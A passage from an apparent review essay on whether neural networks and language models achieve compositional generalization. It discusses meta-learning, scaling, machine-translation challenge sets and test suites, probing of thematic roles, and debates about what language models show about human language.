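In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) later showed that neural networks can be trained to overcome the failure on "jump". They trained a standard Transformer, with no added rules or symbols, on 100,000 small learning problems instead of one large one. Each problem had its own invented language. The network received a few examples, such as "dax" for a red circle and "dax fep" for three red circles, and had to work out what a new combination meant. Because the words changed meaning from one problem to the next, memorising them didn't help, and the network could improve only by getting better at working out meanings from examples and combining them. This kind of training is called meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

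Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of problem to 25 people. The people gave exactly the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. The rates are close partly because Lake and Baroni had trained the network to imitate common human mistakes at about the human rate. When they took the network's most probable answer instead of a random sample, the best version made no mistakes.

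The method also worked on older tests, among them COGS, which asks for the logical form of an English sentence. These are the error rates of the same kind of Transformer under ordinary training and under meta-learning:

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN, "jump" seen only alone | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 51.1% | 0.04% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.1% | 0.9% |

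The meta-trained network failed on every SCAN command that needed a longer output than any in training, and on every COGS sentence with a new and more complex structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that the network handles new items only if they are of a kind it has practised. They had not tested the method on full natural language.

The network had no built-in rules, which supports the design claim. But its practice problems came from a program that generated thousands of small grammars, so the designers had deliberately put compositional structure into the training data. Ordinary text may give a network similar practice to some degree, because newspaper articles and novels constantly introduce names and terms and then reuse them in other sentences.

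### Whether more data is enough

The simplest reply to the early failures is that the networks were too small and had too little data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this with plain networks without attention. Each of their artificial tasks combined a few building blocks from a fixed set, and they kept many of the combinations out of training. As they increased the number of training tasks and the size of the network, it began to handle the combinations left out of training. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations.

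A larger network has more room to memorise, but it need not do so, because combinations multiply much faster than parts. CoGnition's 5 determiners, 11 adjectives and 19 nouns total 35 items but make 1,045 phrases of the form "the smart lawyer". A network that stores each phrase separately needs room for all 1,045, while one that has learned the parts and how to combine them needs far less. Redhardt and colleagues proved that, for their family of tasks, a network can get arbitrarily close to the correct solution with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of building blocks. In networks that generalised, they could also identify the building blocks from the internal vectors with a linear probe.

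Their result holds only if the training tasks cover the space of combinations well enough. The network fails if one building block never occurs, or if some blocks only ever occur with each other. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found, in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, that image-recognition networks generalised because of the variety of combinations in the data, and that quantity alone did not help. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025), the amount of data that networks needed grew faster than the square of the number of different tokens. Doubling the vocabulary required four to six times as much data, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than one with 68 million. Such growth would be a serious obstacle for a language with tens of thousands of words, although most words in a real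 language behave like many others, which should make the problem easier.

The scaling result is also limited in what it shows about language. Redhardt and colleagues' main tasks add the chosen building blocks together, so it matters which blocks are present but not which place each one fills. In that respect the tasks resemble a bag of words, and a network could do very well on them without being able to track who chases whom.

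### Success without intermediate steps

Order matters in the experiments that Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small Transformers to apply several functions to a short string of letters, one after the other. The functions included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and shifting every letter one place along the alphabet. Some networks learned only from the final answers, and others also learned from the result of each step. The researchers tested the networks on sequences of functions that had not occurred in training.

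Networks trained only on final answers did well on some versions of this test and failed completely on others. Pruthi and colleagues traced the difference to a flaw in the tests, which is that two different sequences of operations can compute the same function. For example, keeping the vowels of "orange" gives "oae", which sorts to "aeo". Sorting first gives "aegnor", whose vowels are also "aeo". A network that has learned "keep vowels, then sort" can therefore answer "sort, then keep vowels" without combining the two operations, because it only needs to link the new instruction to a function it already computes.

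They then grouped the sequences by what they computed and divided the groups between training and test:

| What the networks learned from | Test sequences | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | all compute a function also found in training | 70% |
| Final answers only | none compute a function found in training | 4% |
| Final answers only | chains of random letter-substitution tables, where no two chains agree | 0% |
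| Every intermediate step | chains of random letter-substitution tables | nearly perfect |

Pruthi and colleagues suspect that many earlier reports of compositional generalization are artefacts of how the researchers built their tests. Step-by-step training was much more robust, but both kinds of network did worse the more the positions of the functions differed between training and test. For example, if "sort" had mostly come early in the training sequences, the networks made errors when a test put it late.

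These findings and the scaling result can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. A likely explanation is that the tasks combine their parts differently. When a task adds its parts together, a network can learn each part's contribution separately, but when each function works on the output of the one before, no part's contribution stays the same across sequences. Exact equivalences cannot explain the networks' success, because Redhardt and colleagues required different combinations to give different functions.

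Translation resembles both cases. A standard neural translator learns only from finished translations, like the networks trained on final answers, but most words of a translation depend on a few source words. The phrase "red balls" is close to a sum of "red" and "balls", whereas a clause inside a clause is closer to one function applied to the result of another. This distinction is consistent with the errors of Li and colleagues' network, which made few extra errors with adjectives and many with modifiers that had to move. However, Pruthi and colleagues did not test translation, and they leave open whether their results extend to tree-like structures such as sentences.

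They did find a similar effect in a real language model. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict the output of short programs. It improved a lot on functions for which the training data contained a different program computing the same thing, but barely improved on most others. They caution that real programs differ in too many ways to be sure of the cause.

### Which failures remain in large language models

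The early tests are hard to rerun on today's models. A researcher can keep "the smart lawyer" out of a test's own training set, but the phrase almost certainly appeared in the training text of any model trained on a large part of the web. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. Developers of large models also rarely publish their training text.

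The most encouraging translation result comes from *LexMatcher* (2024), which gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further training on CoGnition's sentence pairs. The model then made far fewer errors on the dataset's compounds than earlier translation networks. Without that training, and with only eight example translations in the prompt, it did poorly. The improvement could come from familiarity with the English phrases, a better way of combining words, or both.

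To avoid leakage, Xu and colleagues showed a model all the examples and asked it to write a program that explains them. Each example turned a string of four letters into a grid of 16 squares. Every letter had two possible values and controlled four squares, so there were 16 examples. A program that has found this rule needs only a short table of eight entries, one for each value of each letter. A program that has not found it can still give the right answers by listing all 16 examples. A score of 100 means the short table, and 0 means a program no better than the list:

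| Model | Each letter controls one row | Each letter controls four scattered squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

With scattered squares, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs that were almost always correct but only listed the examples. This is clearly correct behaviour without the rule that would explain it. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably score much higher. The task also requires a model to discover a rule, while a translator has to apply rules that its training text illustrates millions of times.

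Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the behaviour of open models with their internal representations. They tested inferences such as whether a small elephant is an animal (it is), whether it is a small animal (it is not), and whether a turncoat is a kind of coat. Probes found the relevant information in the internal vectors of every model family at above-chance levels, but the models' answers were erratic. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones, and the score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one of the three tasks fell from 78 to 18 after its developers trained it to follow instructions. That drop may reflect how the model responds to the question format more than what it knows about adjectives. Either way, it illustrates Vegner and colleagues' warning that bad behaviour need not mean that the representations are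 missing.

The "daxy" failure is the early one least likely to remain. Meta-learning fixed it in small Transformers, and large models get plenty of practice with new words from ordinary text. Lake and Baroni were more cautious in 2023, writing that preliminary experiments suggested systematicity was still a problem, or at least an open question, for GPT-4.

New sentence structures are a harder problem. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) tested this for English to Japanese, using sentences produced by a rule-based translation program to control the words and grammar exactly. A recurrent network, a Transformer and Llama 2 all scored almost perfectly on sentences like those in training. All three struggled with kinds of phrases that training had not included, and they had more trouble with new structures than with new words in familiar structures. Meta-learning,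 a very different method, also failed on new structures. The best systems of 2026 are far stronger than Llama 2, and their results on whole documents suggest that such errors are now uncommon in ordinary text, at least for languages with plenty of data, though ordinary text contains few structures that are new to a model of that size.

Large models, trained on text that uses idioms in many contexts, translate them much better than earlier systems did, but they still make errors. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) examined 900 translations from nine systems. The best, GPT-4, made a mistake in 28% of cases, and the typical failures were literal, incomplete or missing translations. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), a study of Moroccan Arabic, GPT-4.1 translated 43 of 100 figurative expressions too literally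 and changed the meaning of only 7 in other ways. Neither model is recent, and newer ones probably do better. Still, overly literal translations come from combining the meanings of the words correctly when the expression as a whole means something else.

Automatic evaluation makes it hard to stop translation systems from rendering idioms literally. According to *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), most systems that score a translation without a reference translation score a literal rendering of an idiom higher than an idiomatic one, and the bias is worst in older metrics and smaller models. Training a translation system to score well on such a metric would reward it for translating idioms literally.

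## Who did what to whom: translation errors in relations between words

A translation system can also lose the relations between words in ordinary sentences, where it has met every word and construction many times. The table has one example for each of four kinds of relation. Each wrong translation would satisfy a reader who only wants the gist:

| Relation | English | Wrong translation | What goes wrong |
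| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thematic role | Mary sorely misses Jim. | *Mary manque cruellement à Jim.* | It means that Jim misses Mary. |
| Agreement across a distance | She promised her brother not to be arrogant. | *Elle a promis à son frère de ne pas être arrogant.* | "Arrogant" is masculine, like the brother. |
| Reference of a pronoun | The chairs did not fit under the desks because they were too high. | *Les chaises ne rentraient pas sous les bureaux parce qu'ils étaient trop hauts.* | It means that the desks were too high. |
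| Scope of negation | You must not move the patient. | *Sie müssen den Patienten nicht bewegen.* | It means "You do not have to move the patient." |

Google Translate produced the French for the sentences about Mary and the promise in December 2016. The other two translations are invented.

The subject of *manquer à* is the person who is missed, so the correct translation is *Jim manque cruellement à Mary*. In the promise sentence, French needs the feminine *arrogante*, and to choose it a system must link the adjective to "she" rather than to a closer masculine noun. The masculine pronoun *ils* cannot refer to the chairs, because the French word for chairs is feminine.

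The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence that it applies to. If *p* stands for "you move the patient" and □ for "it is required that", the English sentence means □¬*p* and the German one means ¬□*p*. The German still contains a negation, but it applies to the requirement instead of the movement.

### Judging one phenomenon at a time

A challenge set is a collection of test sentences, each written to check one linguistic phenomenon. For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017), Isabelle, Cherry and Foster wrote 108 short English sentences whose closest French equivalents have a different structure. Almost all the words occurred at least 100 times in their training data, so rare words could not explain the failures. Three bilingual native speakers of French answered one yes-or-no question about each translation and ignored other errors. For the Mary sentence,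 the question was whether the French preserved who misses whom.

They trained a phrase-based system and a neural one on the same 12 million sentence pairs, and also tested Google's neural system, which had at least a hundred times as much data:

| Phenomenon (number of sentences) | Phrase-based | Neural, same data | Google's neural system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb agreement past another noun (3) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
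| Adjective agreement after "ask" or "promise" (4) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Omitted "whom" or "that" (3) | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Preposition left behind, as in "the girl he was dancing with" (6) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Verbs that swap their participants, such as "miss" (3) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All sentences (108) | 31% | 53% | 68% |

The agreement result is good evidence of learned structure, although it rests on three sentences. All three have the verb "should", which is the same in the singular and the plural, so a system could choose between *aurait* and *auraient* only by finding the subject, for example "calls" rather than "mother" in "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us". Both neural systems did this, and the phrase-based system, trained on the same text as one of them, never did. With enough data, Google's system also handled the omitted "whom" that makes "The doctor the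 lawyer helped left" difficult.

The results after "ask" and "promise" are harder to interpret. Every system correctly used a masculine adjective in "She asked her brother not to be arrogant", but also used one in the three "promise" sentences. The systems may have matched the adjective to the nearer noun or used the masculine by default. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because the nearer noun was always masculine.

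The complete failure on "miss" plausibly arises because the English subject is also the French subject for most verbs, and a system that has learned this pattern will reverse the roles when a verb breaks it. On this explanation, the system tracks grammatical subjects but gets the roles wrong.

These differences barely showed up in BLEU scores. A second phrase-based system, which used extra French text, scored 36.5 and the neural system scored 36.9, but on the challenge set the phrase-based system scored 32% and the neural system 53%.

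Challenge sets take a lot of work to write, and a set written for one translation direction does not work for the reverse. *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation* (2018) gives the example of "know", which becomes *savoir* or *connaître* depending on the grammar of its object. The choice arises only when translating into French.

### Comparing a right translation with a nearly right one

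A cheaper method uses the fact that a neural translator can assign a probability to any translation, including one that somebody else wrote. Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, paired human translations with copies that contained one error. Given a source sentence *x*, a correct translation *T* and the faulty copy *T′*, a system passes if

$$p(T \mid x) > p(T' \mid x)$$

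For the doctor sentence, the system would have to prefer "Der Arzt, dem der Anwalt half, ging" to "Der Arzt, der dem Anwalt half, ging". Aharoni and Goldberg wanted this kind of check for their grammar-based systems.

Sennrich made about 97,000 English–German pairs automatically. His program changed the number of a verb or the gender of an article, for instance, or added or removed a negation. "The timing is uncertain" then became *das Timing ist sicher*, which says that it is certain. These are the results for the best English–German system of the 2016 competition:

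| Error in the faulty copy | Pairs | System | Careful human (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article has the wrong gender | 21,813 | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Verb has the wrong number | 35,105 | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Negation added | 22,760 | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Negation removed | 4,043 | 92.7% | 98.5% |

The system was much more likely to accept a translation that had lost a negation than one that had gained one. When the subject was *sie*, which means "she" or "they" depending on the verb, it chose the right verb only 90% of the time.

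The distance between subject and verb made less difference than one might expect. A simpler network that Sennrich trained himself got verb agreement right 95.2% of the time when the two were adjacent and 90.7% when they were more than 15 words apart. Some of that success may not depend on the subject at all, since the English verbs "is" and "are" already show the number.

Passing or failing this test does not show what the system would write. In one pair, the human translator had put the object first, and a network gave a higher probability to the wrong verb form. But the network's own translation put the subject first and was correct. The method also requires access to the probabilities, so it can't be used on services that return only text.

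### Hofstadter's examples

In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described several failures of Google Translate in *The Atlantic*. In the best known, a couple own everything in pairs, including "his car and her car". Google Translate rendered this as *sa voiture et sa voiture*. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so *sa* is a correct translation of both "his" and "her", but the sentence loses the distinction between his car and hers. A translator would add *à lui* and *à elle*.

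Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without understanding it. The example does show that the system lost the contrast that was the whole point of the sentence. But he chose his sentences to make the system fail, so they don't show how often it failed. The 68% from Isabelle and colleagues is more informative about that. The failure also doesn't show that the system represented no relations at all, since it handled the far more intricate grammar of "the girl he was dancing with".

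### Test suites for the systems of 2025 and 2026

The yearly competition now accepts challenge sets from outside researchers, under the name of test suites. Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, tested ten of the strongest systems at WMT25 on 465 items. They judged by the standards of a university course for professional translators and made no allowance for translations that only conveyed the gist. The table has some of their categories, for Wenyiil (a specialised translation system that shared first place), two general models, and the average of all ten systems:

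| Category (items) | Wenyiil | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement outside the verb (39) | 100% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Subordinate clauses (49) | 98.0% | 100% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Long-distance links and questions (27) | 96.3% | 92.6% | 81.5% | 89.3% |
| Coordination and omitted words (27) | 85.2% | 88.9% | 85.2% | 87.8% |
| Verb valency (70) | 91.4% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 87.4% |
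| Multiword expressions (55) | 85.5% | 80.0% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| All items (465) | 93.1% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 89.9% |

Wenyiil failed 32 items. Eight involved multiword expressions and six involved verb valency, the number and kind of participants that a verb takes. Only one involved subordinate clauses, and none involved agreement. The best systems therefore now make few of the grammatical errors that the systems of 2016 made, at least for this well-resourced language pair.

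Translation systems still make errors with valency. In "The skiers skied the trail clean of snow", the skiing makes the trail clean. Russian has no matching construction, so a translator must work out what happened and describe it another way. The ten systems also had trouble with sentences that omit a verb, such as "The doctor ordered tea and the lawyer coffee", averaging 78%, though the suite has only five such sentences.

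Many of the failures involve no error in relations. Some translations of "the course objectives are given to them" put the Russian word for "them" at the end, where a Russian reader expects the most important information. These translations are clumsy, but the students still receive the objectives. The suite therefore overstates how often the best systems get relations wrong in the sentences it covers. It also provides little evidence about negation, which is not among its 13 categories.

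Another WMT25 suite tested first-person statements such as "I bought", whose Russian and Serbian translations normally reveal whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Kocmi and colleagues report that it used 1,000 product reviews and that most systems preferred the masculine. Even systems that were balanced overall favoured masculine forms for some kinds of product and feminine forms for others. English does not mark the speaker's gender here, so the systems chose whichever seemed likely. Manakhimova and colleagues found that 33 of the 42 systems they ran had started to write both forms in such cases, as in *купил(а)*.

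For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) again invited test suites, arguing that a fluent translation among others that seem perfect can still be seriously misleading, and that average scores hide such errors. Researchers could now attach their own prompt to each sentence, choose any pair of languages, and use language models to write and grade the tests. This makes large suites much cheaper to build, but a model grading a test may miss the same errors as the models being tested.

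### Thematic roles inside language models

Test suites show what a system writes, and leave open whether it represents who did what to whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for thematic roles in the internal vectors of four models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They started from 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly do the saving, and compared each with altered versions:

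- "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same roles and a different syntax.
- "The author saved the lawyer" has the same syntax and reversed roles.

In all four models, the vector for the original sentence was closer to the vector for the reversed sentence than to the vector for the passive one. People who rated the same pairs judged the passive sentence more similar to the original than the reversed one.

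Similarity reflects everything in a vector at once, so the vectors could still have encoded the roles less prominently. Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to decide from the vectors whether two sentences assigned the same roles, using 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The classifiers' accuracy mostly stayed below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much better with the attention weights of BERT, the only model whose attention also runs from earlier words to later ones. Using the best single attention head, they reached 79%. In most of the constructions, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient, wherever the two stood in the sentence.

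This seems to conflict with McCoy and colleagues, who could reconstruct simple sentences perfectly from a language model's vector for the full stop, including which of two people was the subject. The results probably differ mostly because of the method. Denning and colleagues used linear classifiers, and they acknowledge that these may miss the information even if it is present.

For translation, the attention heads matter more than the summary vector, because current systems can draw on the vectors of all the source words. But none of the four models is recent, and the experiments did not involve translation.

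The way models store roles also seems to change with their size. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined small models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters. Switching off the neurons associated with the agent made the smaller models worse at identifying the agent but the larger ones better. In the larger models, neurons associated with one role also interfered with others. So a role does not correspond to a fixed group of neurons, and findings about a small network may not carry over to a large one.

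### Being right every time

A system that translates "Mary misses Jim" correctly once may get it wrong on another try or with other names. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four related questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a group counted only if the model answered all four questions correctly on every try.

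If that means four tries at each of four questions, a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get a whole group right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain groups. The models seem to have particular weak spots and are very reliable elsewhere.

This is very weak evidence about language, because the benchmark does not test translation and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The rest came from areas such as arithmetic, following instructions and reasoning. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, which makes the failures look more common than they are in ordinary use.

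But the method would suit translation well. A researcher could translate several versions of "The doctor the lawyer helped left", each with different professions, and count the sentence as correctly translated only if every version preserved who helped whom and who left. Dankers and colleagues' English–Dutch systems would have done badly, since their translations often changed when one irrelevant noun was replaced.

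### Whether people do any better

Defenders of these systems can reply that people misread such sentences too. In experiments that the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira published in 2003, listeners who heard that a dog was bitten by a man sometimes named the dog as the biter. People also misread negation. In 1979, Peter Wason and Shuli Reich studied the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Almost everyone takes it as advice to treat every head injury, but its literal meaning is that every head injury should be ignored, however trivial.

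Only about 70% of participants in Denning and colleagues' study rated sentences with the same roles as more similar than sentences with reversed roles. These ratings don't measure errors in understanding, so they don't provide the further support they seem to. Someone can understand that the man gave the woman the milk in one sentence and that she gave it to him in the other, and still find the two very similar.

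People make few such errors when they take care. Sennrich estimated the human scores in his table by trying 20 pairs of each kind that the best system had got wrong. He could usually pick the correct translation, and he attributed the rest to faulty reference translations and to cases that nobody could decide. The sample is small and he is a single, expert reader, but professional translators also have time to reread a sentence.

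The reply is stronger as an answer to Hofstadter's inference. English speakers learning French often say *je manque* for "I miss", but they know who misses whom and have only made a mistake in French. The same could be true of a translation system, so a wrong translation alone cannot show whether the error arose in interpreting the source or in producing the translation. Ferreira's listeners understood English, including its structure, and still sometimes settled for the more plausible story. Similarly, a network that occasionally reverses roles may represent them but not always use them. A reversal that happens every time with a particular verb, as with "miss" in 2016, suggests that the system never learned something about that verb.

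## What the success of language models can show about human language

In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton used the success of a machine translation system to support a view of everyday human reasoning. But a machine's success at a task cannot by itself show how people do it. Calculators, for example, multiply in binary, although children learn to multiply in base ten.

A machine can, however, undermine an argument that people must work in a certain way. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind must contain symbols because nothing else would guarantee systematicity. Many linguists have argued that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar because no learner could work it all out from the speech they hear. These arguments have the same form:

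1. People can do a certain thing, such as learn a language.
2. Only a system with a certain feature, such as innate grammar, could do it.
3. So people have that feature.

A network that manages without the feature refutes step 2. People may still have the feature, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so. The refutation works only if the network does what people do, learns from similar experience, and did not pick up the feature from somewhere else. Critics have disputed each of these points.

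### Whether a system that learns only from text can understand it

According to Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define meaning as a relation between language and what speakers intend:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* contains every pair of an expression and an intent that it can convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent it conveys. Intents are about things outside language, such as the window in "Open the window!". Text contains the expressions without the intents, so a system trained only on text cannot learn how they are paired.

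In their best-known illustration, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies, although it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one person. Small talk goes well. When the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still get by with "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages used to get that answer. But when she asks how to fight off a bear with a couple of sticks, it has nothing useful to offer.

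Bender and Koller also considered translation systems that some researchers had begun training on separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, their own argument would imply that accurate translation does not require understanding. That conclusion would contradict the premise that a system which translates a sentence well understands it. Without that premise, the 2015 translator is not evidence about understanding.

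The objection does not apply to linguistic structure, though. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could perhaps learn syntax from text, and even a graph of how the words in a sentence relate. So a network might work out who helped whom in "The doctor the lawyer helped left" without knowing what a doctor is. Translating the sentence into German mostly requires knowing these relations. A human translator who has never seen a coconut can also translate the word "coconut" correctly.

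Others reply that text teaches more than Bender and Koller think. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that a language model could in principle master language much as a person does. Piantadosi (2024) argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that meaning lies partly in how concepts relate to each other, which text reveals. He cites a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which a few labelled examples were enough to connect a model's word meanings to the world, at least in simple domains. For example, a model may know from text that orange lies between red and yellow, so once it has seen a few colours with their names, it can place the rest. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar point with vision models, whose internal vectors for things map well onto the vectors that language models learn for the corresponding words.

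*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves, however, that systems that learn from text without its context form impoverished representations of what speakers intend. For example, "It's cold in here" may be a complaint or a request to close the window, and often only the situation shows which.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's representations can have something like sense even if they lack reference.

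Bender and Koller are right that text alone does not contain the link between language and the world, but this largely follows from their definition of meaning. Their prediction that a system trained only on text must eventually fail is weaker. They reason that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that has learned how words combine does not need a list of replies, and Bender and Koller thought that a system might learn such structure from text. The octopus has also seen only two people's messages, whereas language models are trained on many texts about bears. Many current models also learn from images and from carrying out tasks, so the objection now applies mainly to systems that learned only from text, like the translation systems of 2015.

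### Trillions of words and a child's millions

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than large language models do. Children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, while Llama 2 was trained on about two trillion tokens. The success of a network trained on thousands of times more text therefore doesn't refute the argument that children need innate grammar because they hear so little.

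The obvious reply is to train networks on only as much language as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 competition to do this, which received 162 models. Entrants could use 10 million or 100 million words of English. More than half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech, such as conversations with children and film subtitles, and the rest included children's books and Wikipedia.

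The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives that one the higher probability, as in Sennrich's translation test. Another test checks what a model infers when its training examples fit two rules. For instance, the model learns to sort sentences into two groups, and every sentence in one group has both an adjective and the word "the". The test then includes "A big dog barked", which has only the adjective. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always follows the superficial one. The table compares the winning design, ELC-BERT, with the best standard network and with Llama 2:

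| Model | Training text | Grammar pairs | Preference for the grammatical rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Standard network | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Standard network | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.10 |

ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on grammar with about 20,000 times less text. Trained on 10 million words, it also beat the standard network trained on 100 million, so its better design more than made up for having a tenth of the data. Piantadosi concedes that the gap in data is probably the most important limitation of current models as accounts of how children learn, but he had predicted that small changes of architecture would make learning from little data possible. The competition largely supported his prediction for grammar, with the best entry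 scoring only about 3% below people on the grammar pairs.

These conditions were still easier than a child's in some ways. A model could go through its text many times, and Warstadt and colleagues dropped every test sentence containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the small corpus. The models also had only to choose between two sentences, which is easier than speaking. But a child's experience is richer in other ways, because people usually talk to the child about things they can both see. Bender and Koller mention Dutch children who chose to watch German television but did not learn German. Comparing word counts therefore misses many of the differences between children and networks.

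The competition tested grammar and some English comprehension, but not translation. Its results weaken the argument that a learner with a child's amount of data needs innate grammar, but the tasks it covered are far from a child's full ability. Piantadosi cites a study in which models learned most features of syntax and meaning from 10 to 100 million words, and seemed to need the rest of their training for other things, such as knowledge of the world.

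### The structure in the training text

Even a child-sized training set of 10 million words comes from people who know a grammar. A network that learns from those words may owe its success to the structure that speakers gave them. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues develop this objection most fully in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), where they also hold that networks have undermined the classic case for symbols in the mind.

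They rely on a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew between levels of analysis. One can ask why birds can fly and answer with aerodynamics, or ask how they fly and answer with feathers and muscles. Marr distinguished three such levels for information processing. Applied to translation, they look like this:

| Level | What one asks | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | What is the problem, and what would an ideal solution look like? | Find a sentence in the other language that means the same, including who did what to whom |
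| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps approximate the solution? | Rules that rearrange syntax trees, or attention over vectors |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Neurons, or graphics processors |

A grammar can belong to either of the top two levels. It may describe which translations are correct, or it may list the rules the system applies. A system's translations can closely fit a grammar even if the system does not apply its rules.

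Griffiths and colleagues go through three abilities that researchers have taken as signs of symbols at the algorithmic level. For each, they argue that networks now do roughly as well as people by the same standards:

- **Compositionality.** Large models combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning experiment produced a network that combined invented words about as well as people did.
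- **Productivity, the ability to handle structures never met before.** About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and they were generally grammatical.
- **Inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one explanation of its data to another.** Told that "1,2 → 3" is valid, one learner may expect "3,4 → 5" and another "3,4 → 3". Only symbolic models used to reproduce the biases that let people learn from a few examples, but networks can acquire such biases through meta-learning.

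People also fall short of the symbolic ideal. For example, knowledge of the world affects whether people and language models judge an argument logically valid. Griffiths and colleagues therefore think that the abilities neural networks have developed no longer count as evidence that mental processes are symbolic. However, the networks developed these abilities only after training on products of symbolic systems, among which the researchers count natural language, computer code, mathematics and artificial grammars. They conclude that symbolic systems describe the problem to be solved, at the computational level, while networks increasingly explain how minds approximate the solution, at the algorithmic level.

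Lake, a co-author of the 2025 paper, had earlier argued for building compositional knowledge into machines. The meta-learning results probably explain much of Lake's change of view. The change is only partial, because the paper leaves open whether networks can develop these abilities without so much exposure to symbolic systems.

The weakness in the objection from structure in the data is that "speakers who have grammar" can mean two things. If it means that speakers' brains apply symbolic rules, the objection assumes an answer to the question in dispute, because the brains that produced the text may themselves be networks that only approximate a grammar. If it means that the sentences follow patterns that a grammar describes, the claim avoids this problem, and it is all that Griffiths and colleagues need. It also answers Hansen and colleagues, who credited the success of neural translation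 to giving up symbolic compositionality, because the networks were designed without it but still trained on text that has it.

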